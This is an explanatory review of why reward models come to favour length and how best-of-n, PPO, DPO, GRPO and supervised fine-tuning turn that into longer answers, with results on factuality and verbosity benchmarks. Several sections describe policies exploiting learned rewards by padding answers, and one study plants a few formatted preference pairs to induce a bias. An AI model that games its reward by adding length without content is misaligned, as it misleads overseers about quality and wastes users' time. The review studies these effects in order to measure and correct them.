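Even if raters judge informativeness perfectly and ignore length, a reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward length, because length helps predict which answer they will choose.

A small linear example shows why. Let *I* be the true informativeness of an answer, measured from the average, with variance 1. The model has two clues to it. One is the length *L*, and the other is *C*, the model's own imperfect reading of the content:

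$$L = I + \varepsilon_L, \qquad C = I + \varepsilon_C, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon_L) = 1, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon_C) = \sigma^2$$

The two noise terms are independent of *I* and of each other. Length has no effect on informativeness here. It merely tends to be greater when there is more to say. The model predicts *I* as *aC* + *bL* and chooses the weights that minimize the average squared error. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations:

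$$(1+\sigma^2)\,a + b = 1, \qquad a + 2b = 1$$

If the model's direct reading of content is as accurate as an estimate based on length, σ² = 1 and both weights are 1/3. If content is harder to read, with σ² = 4, the weight on content falls to 1/9 and the weight on length rises to 4/9. Length then counts four times as much as content, although the raters are as fair as before.

The training has worked correctly. With σ² = 4, a model that used content alone would have an average squared error of 0.80, and adding length cuts this to 0.44. More data of the same kind wouldn't reduce the weight on length, because the weights are already the best possible for that data. Reading the content more accurately would reduce it, and at σ² = 0.1 the weight on length drops to 0.08.

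Padding an answer by one unit changes its length but not *I*, and it doesn't change *C* either if the model doesn't recognize the filler. The predicted informativeness still rises by 0.33 in the easy case and 0.44 in the hard one. The prediction was right on average for answers like those in the training data, where length and content increased together.

Rater bias adds to this effect. If raters reward *I* + *βL* instead of *I*, the best weight on length becomes *b* + *β*, since the model can observe length exactly. A weight of 0.44 could come from unbiased raters and content that is hard for the model to measure, or from easier content and raters with a bias of 0.11. In this example the weight on content would distinguish the two cases, but a real reward model has no separate, labelled measure of content to inspect.

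The example exaggerates how well length usually indicates informativeness. The correlation between the two is 0.71 in the example, whereas real preference data often show a weak link between length and choice. If the noise in length had a variance of 9, the correlation would be 0.32, and the weight on length in the hard case would fall from 0.44 to 0.08. But even a small weight can matter when adding words is much easier than adding information.

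### Length in trained reward models

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration with real preferences in *Loose lips sink ships*. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" dataset, in which people had compared pairs of assistant answers, and used it to score 4,000 answers from a model that had only had supervised fine-tuning. Their plot shows the scores rising clearly with length, though they give no correlation coefficient.

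Shen and colleagues treat length as a confounder, a feature that influences the learned reward and is also associated with the qualities people want. They suggest that this association could arise because annotators favour long answers or because length and quality have a common cause. They also warn that a reward model influenced by length in this way can score almost perfectly on held-out pairs and still fail on new kinds of answers. The linear example shows the same problem, since relying on length improves the test result when held-out pairs come from the same source and have the same link between length and informativeness.

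The plot alone is weak evidence of bias, because some of the longer answers may have been better. It can also mislead because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards for two answers to the same prompt. Adding ten points to the reward for every answer to one prompt would change none of the predicted choices. If prompts that call for long answers happen to receive higher rewards overall, reward will rise with length across prompts even if the reward model ignores length when comparing answers to the same prompt.

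Hu and colleagues scored GPT-4's concise, ordinary and detailed answers with ten widely used reward models. On average, all ten scored the concise answers lowest and the detailed ones highest. The average lead of detailed over ordinary answers ranged from 0.31 to 1.96 points across the models. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.31 gives the detailed answer a 58% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 1.96 gives it an 88% chance, though some reward models' scores may not follow that formula closely.

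The agreement is striking, but it has the same weakness as the human comparisons, since the detailed answers presumably contained more information. The result shows that reward models favour the kind of long answer GPT-4 writes when asked for detail. Testing whether they also favour padding requires holding the content fixed. This distinction matters when a policy is trained against the reward, as in Singhal and colleagues' study of length, because training can then push the policy towards whichever kind of long answer is easiest to produce.

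Shen and colleagues propose a correction that relies on length being easier to detect than content. They train a small side model to absorb the effect of length, and add random noise to the numbers that represent each word in its input. The noise blurs the meaning of the text but leaves the number of words unchanged. In the linear example, this amounts to raising σ² so that the side model can learn little except length.

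### How few pairs can create a preference

A reward model can learn to favour a surface feature even if few pairs in its training data show that preference. Zhang and colleagues showed this with bold text and lists. They took pairs from UltraFeedback whose scores differed clearly, removed all pairs that contained the formatting in question, and added a small number of pairs in which the two answers were identical except that the preferred one had bold text or a list. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on each mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs that again differed only in formatting.

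| Share of planted pairs | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | Not reported | 79.5% |

The starting collection had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is about 500 pairs at most. For lists, a fifth of that number was enough to raise the win rate by 20 points. Zhang and colleagues also interpret the 57.5% in the first row as a remaining bias towards bold text. With 200 test pairs, a reward model with no preference would score that far from 50% only about one time in 25, so they are probably right, though the evidence is not strong.

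The win rates measure how often the reward model scores the formatted version higher, not by how much. Even a tiny bonus for bold text decides the comparison when two answers are otherwise identical, but the same bonus might hardly matter when they differ in substance.

The 0.7% figure also doesn't apply to length. The researchers had removed bold text from the rest of the data, so nothing contradicted the planted pairs. But the two answers in almost every preference pair differ in length, so five hundred pairs that favoured the longer answer would compete with tens of thousands of others, many of which favour the shorter one. Length bias probably needs a broader tendency in the data to favour longer answers, and the word counts in most of these datasets show one.

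### When the easier feature wins

Two features can also be so closely correlated in the training data that a model could fit the data equally well by learning either one. Suppose a classifier must distinguish computer code containing Spanish text from ordinary English prose. A rule that detects code and a rule that detects Spanish would both classify every example correctly. Which rule the classifier learns depends on which is easier to learn, and only testing it on Spanish prose or code with English text would reveal which one it learned.

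A reward model can easily detect length, because every answer has one and measuring it requires no knowledge of the subject. To judge informativeness, the model must understand the question, check the claims and notice repetition. If the longer answer were also the more informative one in every pair, a reward model could fit the data perfectly by learning only to prefer longer answers.

However, strong spurious patterns don't always harm a model's performance. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted nine patterns in training data for arithmetic, questions about a passage and instructions with strict constraints, with the pattern appearing in either 10% or 90% of the examples. They trained three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO, a relative of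 DPO that learns from answers marked individually as good or bad. The table gives average accuracy on ordinary test questions for five of the patterns, at 10% and 90%.

| Planted pattern | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: correct solutions contain "the", "number" or "in" | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Arithmetic: correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
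| Passage: correct answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Passage: the answer is never near the start | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Passage: every chosen answer is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

The largest drop in accuracy came from supervised fine-tuning with the "no answer" pattern. A model that has learned to reply that way will fail most answerable questions. Accuracy fell far less after DPO with the same pattern. Restricting arithmetic answers to between 1 and 5 could also have taught the models to give wrong answers, but accuracy rose after supervised fine-tuning and barely changed after DPO. Planted words and dates made almost no difference to accuracy, though the models may still have learned them. Shuieh and colleagues measured only whether the answers were right, and a model can add an unnecessary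 date and still answer correctly. They also had no condition without planted patterns, so the comparison would not show any harm that had already occurred at 10%.

Padding resembles the unnecessary date, since a model can add either without changing the answer. A test of accuracy could therefore miss a strong habit of writing too much. The comparison with length ends there, because none of the nine patterns concerns the length of answers in preference data, and the policies in the experiments were trained directly, without a separate reward model. No training method was best overall, since DPO and KTO did better in arithmetic, while supervised fine-tuning usually did better on passages.

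Unlike the data in all these experiments, real preference data contain many counterexamples. If the longer answer wins 60% of the time, the shorter one wins the other 40%, and a reward model that scored answers by length alone would get those pairs wrong. Training can reduce these errors by teaching the model about content, but length remains a useful clue as long as it helps predict the raters' choices beyond what the model can predict from content.

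## How training turns a preference for length into longer answers

A reward model's preference for length affects answers only once someone uses its scores to select them or train a policy. Selection or training can turn a slight preference into much longer answers, because both favour whatever raises the score most easily.

### How selection magnifies a small preference

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-*n* sampling, which involves no training. The policy writes *n* answers to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward.

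Suppose a reward model gives one point for each good sleep tip, with partial credit, plus 0.003 points for every word, so 100 words of filler add 0.3 points. Suppose too that the lengths of the policy's answers to the sleep question have a standard deviation of 100 words, and that length and the number of tips are unrelated and normally distributed.

The effect of selection depends on how much the number of tips varies. If the number of tips has a standard deviation of 1, the reward model scores the longer of two random answers higher 59% of the time, which is close to the rates in some real preference data. That rate rises to 81% if the standard deviation is only 0.2. The table shows the average difference between the selected answer and a random one.

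| Answers sampled | Tips vary a lot: extra words | Tips vary a lot: extra tips | Tips vary little: extra words | Tips vary little: extra tips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 1.0 | 86 | 0.1 |
| 16 | 51 | 1.7 | 147 | 0.2 |
| 64 | 67 | 2.2 | 195 | 0.3 |

The reward function is the same in both cases, but selection can only act on differences between the available answers. Length accounts for 8% of both the variance in reward and the gain in reward in the first case, and 69% of both in the second. If a policy's answers already include most of the tips it can produce, selection will therefore mainly make the answers longer.

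Reinforcement learning can go further, because it makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common and then samples again. For the standard objective with a KL penalty, Lamparth and colleagues give the best possible policy as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In the example, 100 extra words give an answer a 57% chance of winning a comparison under the Bradley–Terry formula. At the optimum for β = 0.1, they multiply the longer answer's probability relative to the shorter one's by *e*³, or about 20. The average answer becomes 300 words longer, while in the second case it gains only 0.4 tips. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because real training usually stops short of this optimum and real lengths aren't normally distributed.

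Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers the same way, and so score the same on a test of ranking accuracy, but still produce policies that write answers of very different lengths.

### Where the reward gain came from

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the gain in reward comes with longer answers. They trained Llama-7B models on three preference datasets with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for fine-tuning language models. For WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions from the Stack Exchange websites, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains assistant dialogues in which a model wrote both answers, one from a prompt that asked for a better answer and the other from a prompt that asked for a worse one.

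| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at similar length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
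| Share of gain at similar length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

The correlations were calculated among eight answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts can't explain them. The WebGPT data has the weakest preference for length, but the reward model trained on it has the strongest correlation between length and reward. That reward model was also the least accurate, as one would expect if reward models rely more on length when content is hard to judge.

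To divide up the gain in reward, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each bin:

$$\text{gain at similar length} = \sum_b w_b\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\right)$$

where *w*ᵦ is the share of all answers, from both models, that fall in bin *b*. The rest of the gain comes from answers moving into longer bins, which tend to have higher rewards.

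For WebGPT, few answers from before and after PPO had similar lengths, so the 2.0% figure is based on limited evidence. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept lengths closer together. The share of the gain at similar length was then 15.1% for WebGPT, 56.5% for Stack and 19.1% for RLCD. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already near its 256-token limit and could not get much longer.

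Even so, the remainder isn't all padding. If an answer gains two good tips and 60 words, it moves to a longer bin, and the method counts the resulting gain as an effect of length. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which mixture a strong magnet can separate. Before PPO, the model chose paper and plastic cups. Afterwards, it gave a much longer and better answer, correctly choosing iron and aluminium nails and adding a paragraph on why the other options were wrong.

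Changing the reward gives stronger evidence about the cause. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs from the Stack data until the longer answer was preferred half the time at each size of length difference. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and answers after PPO averaged 148 tokens instead of 257. Simulated raters preferred these shorter answers 57% of the time. In another experiment, the scores from a harmlessness reward model had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO with that reward didn't lengthen answers. The reward therefore largely determines whether PPO produces longer answers.

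### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores everything except length:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when an answer has exactly *L* tokens and falls as the answer gets longer or shorter. *L* is 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. For comparison, another method samples eight answers from the original model and keeps the longest. The table gives each method's win rate against the original model, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

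| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward reproduced most or all of the learned reward's advantage in each setting. For WebGPT, its answers were about half as long as the learned reward's, so most of the learned reward's extra length there did little to raise the win rate.

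The raters may have been responding to more than length. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers was longer than the answer from length-only training, yet its win rate was at or near chance. Training without the KL penalty also produced longer answers with lower win rates. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive text, so the policy has to become more descriptive to reach the target length. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much information the answers contained.

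The raters were also simulated. The experiment used AlpacaFarm, an evaluation that combines 12 annotators based on OpenAI models and may itself favour length. It reproduced a win rate among these model raters, but didn't establish that people would like the two sets of answers equally or that the answers were equally correct. Still, the learned rewards did no better on average than a formula that doesn't use the answer's content, which is a serious problem for them.

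### How DPO produces longer answers

DPO also lengthens answers, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. In Singhal and colleagues' three settings, DPO increased average length from 100 to 164 tokens, from 203 to 248 and from 59 to 68. Each increase was smaller than the one PPO produced.

Training can lengthen answers by far more than the length gap in the data. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogue data and on summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred answers were only 5% longer than rejected ones in the dialogues (79.6 tokens against 75.7) and 8% longer in the summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and smaller values of β produced longer answers.

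Most of the growth in length came early. In a dialogue run with β = 0.1, answers were almost twice as long as the original model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Their win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point, though further training kept making them longer. Park and colleagues suggest that the model quickly learns to write more and then fails to learn subtler features of good answers.

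DPO treats the policy itself as a reward model. The implicit reward for an answer with *T* tokens is

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

and training widens the lead of the chosen answer over the rejected one. On answers from the dataset, Park and colleagues found that this reward had little or no correlation with length. On the policy's own answers, length explained 30–46% of its variance. They conclude that the policy exploits the implicit reward on answers unlike those in the data.

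However, part of that correlation follows from the arithmetic. In answers sampled from the policy, each term in the sum is zero or positive on average, because that average is a KL divergence. Longer answers have more terms, so their implicit reward would tend to be higher even if the policy had learned nothing about length.

The sum may also affect what the policy learns. If training makes every token of a chosen answer 2% more likely and β is 0.1, a 100-token answer gains 0.2 points of implicit reward and a 300-token answer gains 0.6. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO therefore overestimates the reward of long chosen answers, underestimates that of short ones and learns more from the long ones. The claim that it learns more from long answers doesn't necessarily follow, because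 a pair with more tokens contributes more terms to the update, but DPO also reduces a pair's weight as the chosen answer's lead over the rejected answer grows.

Their experiments are therefore more informative than the argument. They took 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback in which the chosen answer was longer and 27,000 in which it was shorter. They trained Tulu 2 13B on each set, once with ordinary DPO and once with a version that compares equal numbers of randomly sampled tokens from the two answers. The table shows average scores on five benchmarks, most of which measure accuracy.

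| Training pairs | Ordinary DPO | Equal numbers of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52.0 | 52.8 |
| Chosen answer longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen answer shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |

Equalizing the token counts while keeping the same pairs removed most of the collapse in the last row. Poor data would have hurt both versions, so the mismatch in token counts must have caused most of the collapse.

The effect on length was smaller. Training on the full dataset lengthened Tulu's answers to AlpacaEval 2 prompts from 262 to 372 tokens with ordinary DPO and to 339 with equal numbers of tokens. The mismatch in token counts thus accounts for about 30% of the growth. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) likewise derives a dependence on length from DPO's loss and reports answers 10–40% shorter after correcting for it.

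DPO doesn't lengthen every model's answers. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 421 tokens before DPO and 422 after. They attribute this to the model's extensive earlier training, which already included reinforcement learning and DPO. Their correction didn't always shorten answers either. The Reddit summaries averaged 70 tokens with the correction and 54 with ordinary DPO.

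### How GRPO's loss affects length

GRPO, the algorithm behind most of the rubric experiments, can change length even when the reward has no connection with it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, trace this to a division in the loss. GRPO gives answer *i* an advantage *A*ᵢ, which is its distance from the group's average reward in standard deviations. Leaving out the terms that limit the size of each update, the objective for a group of *G* answers is

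$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}\, A_i$$

where |*y*ᵢ| is the answer's length and π_old is the policy before the update. Suppose a group has two right answers and two wrong ones, with one of each at 100 tokens and one of each at 400. Right answers have an advantage of 1 and wrong ones −1, and the division spreads that advantage over the tokens.

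| | 100 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, push per token | +0.01 | +0.0025 |
| Wrong answer, push per token | −0.01 | −0.0025 |

Training reinforces short correct answers more strongly than long ones. It also penalises long wrong answers less than short ones, so wrong answers tend to get longer. This is an artefact of the loss and can occur even if the model has not learned that long answers are more informative. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the reward checked only whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct.

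In an experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, answers became longer as the reward rose, both with ordinary GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, which drops the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. With ordinary GRPO, answers kept growing after the improvement in reward had slowed. Dr. GRPO restrained this growth and made wrong answers much shorter. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

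Liu and colleagues found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO. One was TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues used, so the division may also have contributed to the growth in answer length in their study. It is unlikely to be the main cause, because answers shortened sharply when that team balanced the Stack data.

Later work shows that training can make outputs longer or shorter, depending on which answers earn the reward. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on right answers alone. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) trains a model to find objects in crowded images. Shorter outputs were more likely to score well at the start of training, so the same division by length pushed the model towards listing too few objects.

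The overall effect may also be small. In the example, the encouragement and the penalties cancel across the group, and *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that they roughly balance in ordinary GRPO. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that weighs whole answers instead of single tokens. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) points out that replacing the division with an average over all the tokens in a group gives longer answers more influence. If the wrong answers are longer, they dominate the update.

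*Cliff* (2026) offers a simple way to count the remaining pressure. An answer with *L*ᵢ tokens has *L*ᵢ − 1 tokens that continue the text and one that ends it. If every token counts equally, the total push towards continuing is

$$\sum_i A_i (L_i - 1) = \sum_i A_i L_i$$

because the advantages in a group add up to zero. With a right-or-wrong reward, the sum is positive only when the right answers are longer on average. *Cliff* calls GRPO a "faithful amplifier" of this correlation and concludes that a policy can't exploit length when the reward checks correctness. With a reward that favours length, however, high-scoring answers will tend to be longer whether or not they contain more information, and the same sum will push the policy to write more.

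Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained a newer model, Qwen3-8B, on a preference reward with its separate reasoning switched off. With ordinary GRPO, its answers became longer. Their published GRPO objective doesn't divide by answer length, so if their code matches it, such division can't have caused the growth. When they scaled the reward down for longer answers, the model gained as much reward with significantly fewer tokens on average, so at least some of the added length was unnecessary for the score.

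### Imitating long demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning also teaches a model when to stop, although it has no reward to exploit. Every demonstration ends with a special token, and a model trained on long demonstrations learns to produce that token later.

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 longest answers from Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 instructions with model-written answers. On AlpacaEval 2, its answers were on average roughly three times as long as those of the same model trained on all of Alpaca. For Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, they were twice as long. The 1,000 longest answers probably also came with instructions that called for more detail, so the subset differed in its tasks as well as its answer length.

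The resulting answers differed in more than length. People told to disregard length preferred the model trained on the longest answers in 71% of 425 comparisons. Zhao and colleagues also prevented the model trained on the full collection from stopping before its 150th token, which made its answers about as long. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 still rated the model trained on the longest answers higher. But this is a crude way to match length, since the extra text may be poor.

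The length of a model's answers also doesn't depend only on the length of its demonstrations. The demonstrations in LIMA, a set of 1,000 curated examples, were more than twice as long as the longest 1,000 from Alpaca, yet models trained on the two sets wrote answers of similar length. The models probably also learned which instructions call for long answers. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite the Alpaca demonstrations for style, structure and detail, the win rate of the model trained on them rose from 3.2% to 6.0% against GPT-4 Turbo, while its answers became slightly shorter. During one training run on the rewritten data, answers grew longer at first, then became steadily shorter while the win rate kept rising.

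## Whether longer answers say more

Training can make a model write more, but readers don't necessarily learn more. The most direct check is to compare the model's answers before and after fine-tuning. But fine-tuning also changes the model's knowledge, so an answer may improve for reasons unrelated to its length. Asking one model for both short and long answers keeps its knowledge fixed, but a request for brevity can also change an answer's format or remove its reasoning steps. Researchers can instead cut or add to a finished answer. This method gives them the most control, but someone has to choose what to cut, and a clumsy cut can damage the surrounding text.

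### Medical answers before and after fine-tuning

In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train six general models on about 534,000 medical examples, with answers written by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. After this training, all six gave longer answers to the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, graded the answers against the physicians' criteria. The researchers also reported a length-adjusted score, which subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers.

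| Model | Characters per answer | Score | Length-adjusted score | Points gained per 1,000 extra characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 3,250 → 5,061 | 39.4 → 49.3 | 35.7 → 40.3 | 5.5 |
| Apertus-8B | 1,644 → 5,023 | 26.0 → 42.1 | 27.0 → 33.2 | 4.8 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 1,410 → 3,440 | 26.6 → 41.6 | 28.3 → 37.4 | 7.4 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 2,233 → 4,534 | 39.9 → 43.5 | 39.3 → 36.0 | 1.5 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 1,142 → 3,651 | 18.7 → 34.0 | 21.2 → 29.1 | 6.1 |
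| Gemma-3-27B | 4,749 → 5,509 | 55.4 → 56.2 | 47.3 → 45.9 | 1.1 |

Apertus-70B's answers grew by about 1,800 characters and scored about 10 points higher. The length adjustment subtracts 5.3 points for that much extra text, leaving an adjusted gain of 4.6. A model's adjusted score rises if it gains more than 2.94 points per 1,000 extra characters. EuroLLM-22B and Gemma-3-27B gained less than that, so their adjusted scores fell.

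Part of Apertus-70B's gain probably remains when answers have similar lengths because the model learned some medicine as well as a longer style. Its average on four multiple-choice medical tests, where only the chosen letter counts, rose from 50.6% to 55.9%. Gemma-4-31B also compared its answers with the original model's on 516 cases written by clinicians. The fine-tuned model won 89.1% of comparisons overall and 85.8% on the 88 cases where the two answers had similar lengths. Length seems to have mattered more for Apertus-8B, whose win rate fell from 75.3% overall to 59.5% on similar-length answers, though there were only 42 such cases. These matched comparisons cover only answers of similar length, so they can't show whether the extra text helped in the remaining cases.

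The adjustment also doesn't show that the other 5.3 points came from padding, because it deducts the same amount for every character. If a model adds a 340-character paragraph on when to call an ambulance and earns one point for it, the adjustment subtracts that whole point, even if the patient needed the paragraph.

The scores for different types of criteria suggest that much of the added text had content. In the four models whose adjusted scores rose, completeness improved by 19 to 32 points and accuracy by 4 to 7. Emergency referrals were among the topics that improved most, by 20 to 25 points. But communication quality fell in four of the six models. Apertus-70B gave more medical content but also became worse at following explicit instructions, dropping from 63.4% to 42.9% on a separate test.

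The raw gains may also be somewhat too large. On answers from gpt-oss-120b, Gemma-4-31B gave scores 6.9 points higher than OpenAI reported with its own grader, GPT-4.1. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found that Gemma was more lenient on the criteria specific to each conversation, which are probably the ones extra detail is most likely to meet.

### More facts, but less reliable ones

A longer answer also gives a model more chances to be wrong. In the rubric experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, the number of false claims rose with coverage, but the share of claims that were false did not. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* that the share can rise too.

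In one study, researchers asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people, in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. An automatic checker split each biography into individual facts and looked for support, first on Wikipedia and then through Google. The share of supported facts, or factual precision, fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

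Readers of the longer biographies still get much more information. If the number of facts is proportional to length, a 500-word biography has about 4.8 times as many supported facts as a 100-word one, and 8.6 times as many unsupported ones. Nearly 90% of the added facts are supported. A curious reader may accept the extra unsupported facts, but someone writing an obituary may not. Factual precision also doesn't measure whether the reader needed the facts.

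Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline. The first was that early mistakes lead to later ones. An unsupported fact was slightly more likely to be followed by another, with a correlation of about 0.1, but the link did not extend beyond the next fact. The researchers also planted errors in the first sentence, such as a changed birth date, and had the model continue. Precision in the first sentence fell from 97.1% to 83.0%. In the rest of the biography it was 91.2%, slightly higher than the 90.8% without planted errors.

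Another possibility was that the model becomes less accurate as the text it has already written gets longer. To test this, GPT-4o was asked to write a 200-word section on each person's career after a section on early life. Lengthening the early-life section from 100 words to about 400 barely changed precision in the career section, which went from 92.5% to 92.3%.

Zhao and colleagues favour the remaining explanation, which they call facts exhaustion, in which the model uses its most reliable facts first and then has to fill the rest of the answer with less reliable ones. To test this, they compared 400 words about one part of a person's life with 400 words split between two parts. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% when each answer covered one part and 88.3% when it covered both. The other pairs of topics showed similar differences.

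Exhaustion also fits the figures from the biographies without planted errors. Precision was 97% in the first sentence, 92% in the second, and 91% on average across all sentences after the first. Most of the decline therefore comes as soon as the biography moves beyond basic facts.

However, the checker's errors could explain part of this pattern. It disagreed with human annotators on about 11% of facts, which is more than the share it marked as unsupported at any length. Longer biographies probably include more obscure details, which the checker may mark as unsupported because they are hard to find online, even when they are true. The exhaustion experiment has the same weakness, since 400 words on someone's early life will include more obscure details than 200. All the answers also came from GPT-4o, and other models may run out of reliable facts at shorter or longer lengths.

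### When one fact is enough

For some questions, even accurate extra facts add little. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) introduced YapBench, a set of 304 prompts that need only a very short answer. Of these, 126 are requests for a single fact, 118 are requests for one line of code, and 60 are unclear or nearly empty messages, such as "help" or "42", that need only a short question or acknowledgement in reply.

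For each prompt, the researchers wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest one that is still correct and clear. They then counted how many more characters each model used:

$$\text{excess length} = \max\{0,\ \text{length of the model's answer} - \text{length of the minimal answer}\}$$

For example, the minimal answer to a question about the freezing point of water in Celsius is "0". A 147-character answer that adds the Fahrenheit figure and a note about pressure and impurities has an excess of 146 characters. A model's overall score is the average of its median excesses in the three categories.

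Across 76 models, the score ranged from 23 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1,427 for GLM-4.5. GPT-5.2 scored 87, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 97 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 226. Many models were concise in one category and wordy in another. GPT-5 typically added 8.5 characters to a factual answer but 272.5 to an unclear prompt, while Grok 4 added 248 to a factual answer and 2 to a line of code. When the whole prompt was "42", Gemini 3 Flash wrote about molybdenum, rainbows, a baseball player and the asterisk before asking what the user had in mind.

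Borisov and colleagues report a slight tendency for newer models to write more, with a correlation of 0.21 between release date and score across 57 models. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about 12% of the time, so the trend is doubtful. The benchmark also tests only finished assistants, so it can't show how much of their excess length came from fine-tuning.

Extra text can be useful. An American reader may well want the freezing point in Fahrenheit, and the longer answers about Jupiter printed in the paper add correct facts about the planet's size. But extra text can also introduce an error into an answer that was already complete. Asked for the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury. It then gave Mercury's diameter as 4,879 km and Pluto's as 2,377 km, but said Pluto was larger.

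YapBench doesn't score correctness. It penalizes a wrong answer only for its length, so a short one can get a perfect score. Borisov and colleagues assume that almost any modern assistant can answer the factual and coding prompts correctly, which is reasonable for questions this easy. They plan to add tasks where detail helps, so that the benchmark doesn't reward models for being too brief.

### What happens when models are told to be brief

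Extra text can also accompany a wrong final answer. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. Small models did better than large ones on 115 of the problems. Hakim then gave these problems again to four larger and three smaller models, with instructions to be brief, such as to solve a mathematics problem in under 50 words.

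The larger models' median answer shrank from 197 tokens to 78, and their accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%. The smaller models' accuracy fell by 3.1 points, and their lead over the larger models narrowed from 44.2 points to 14.8. Hakim concludes that large models elaborate too much and make mistakes as they do.

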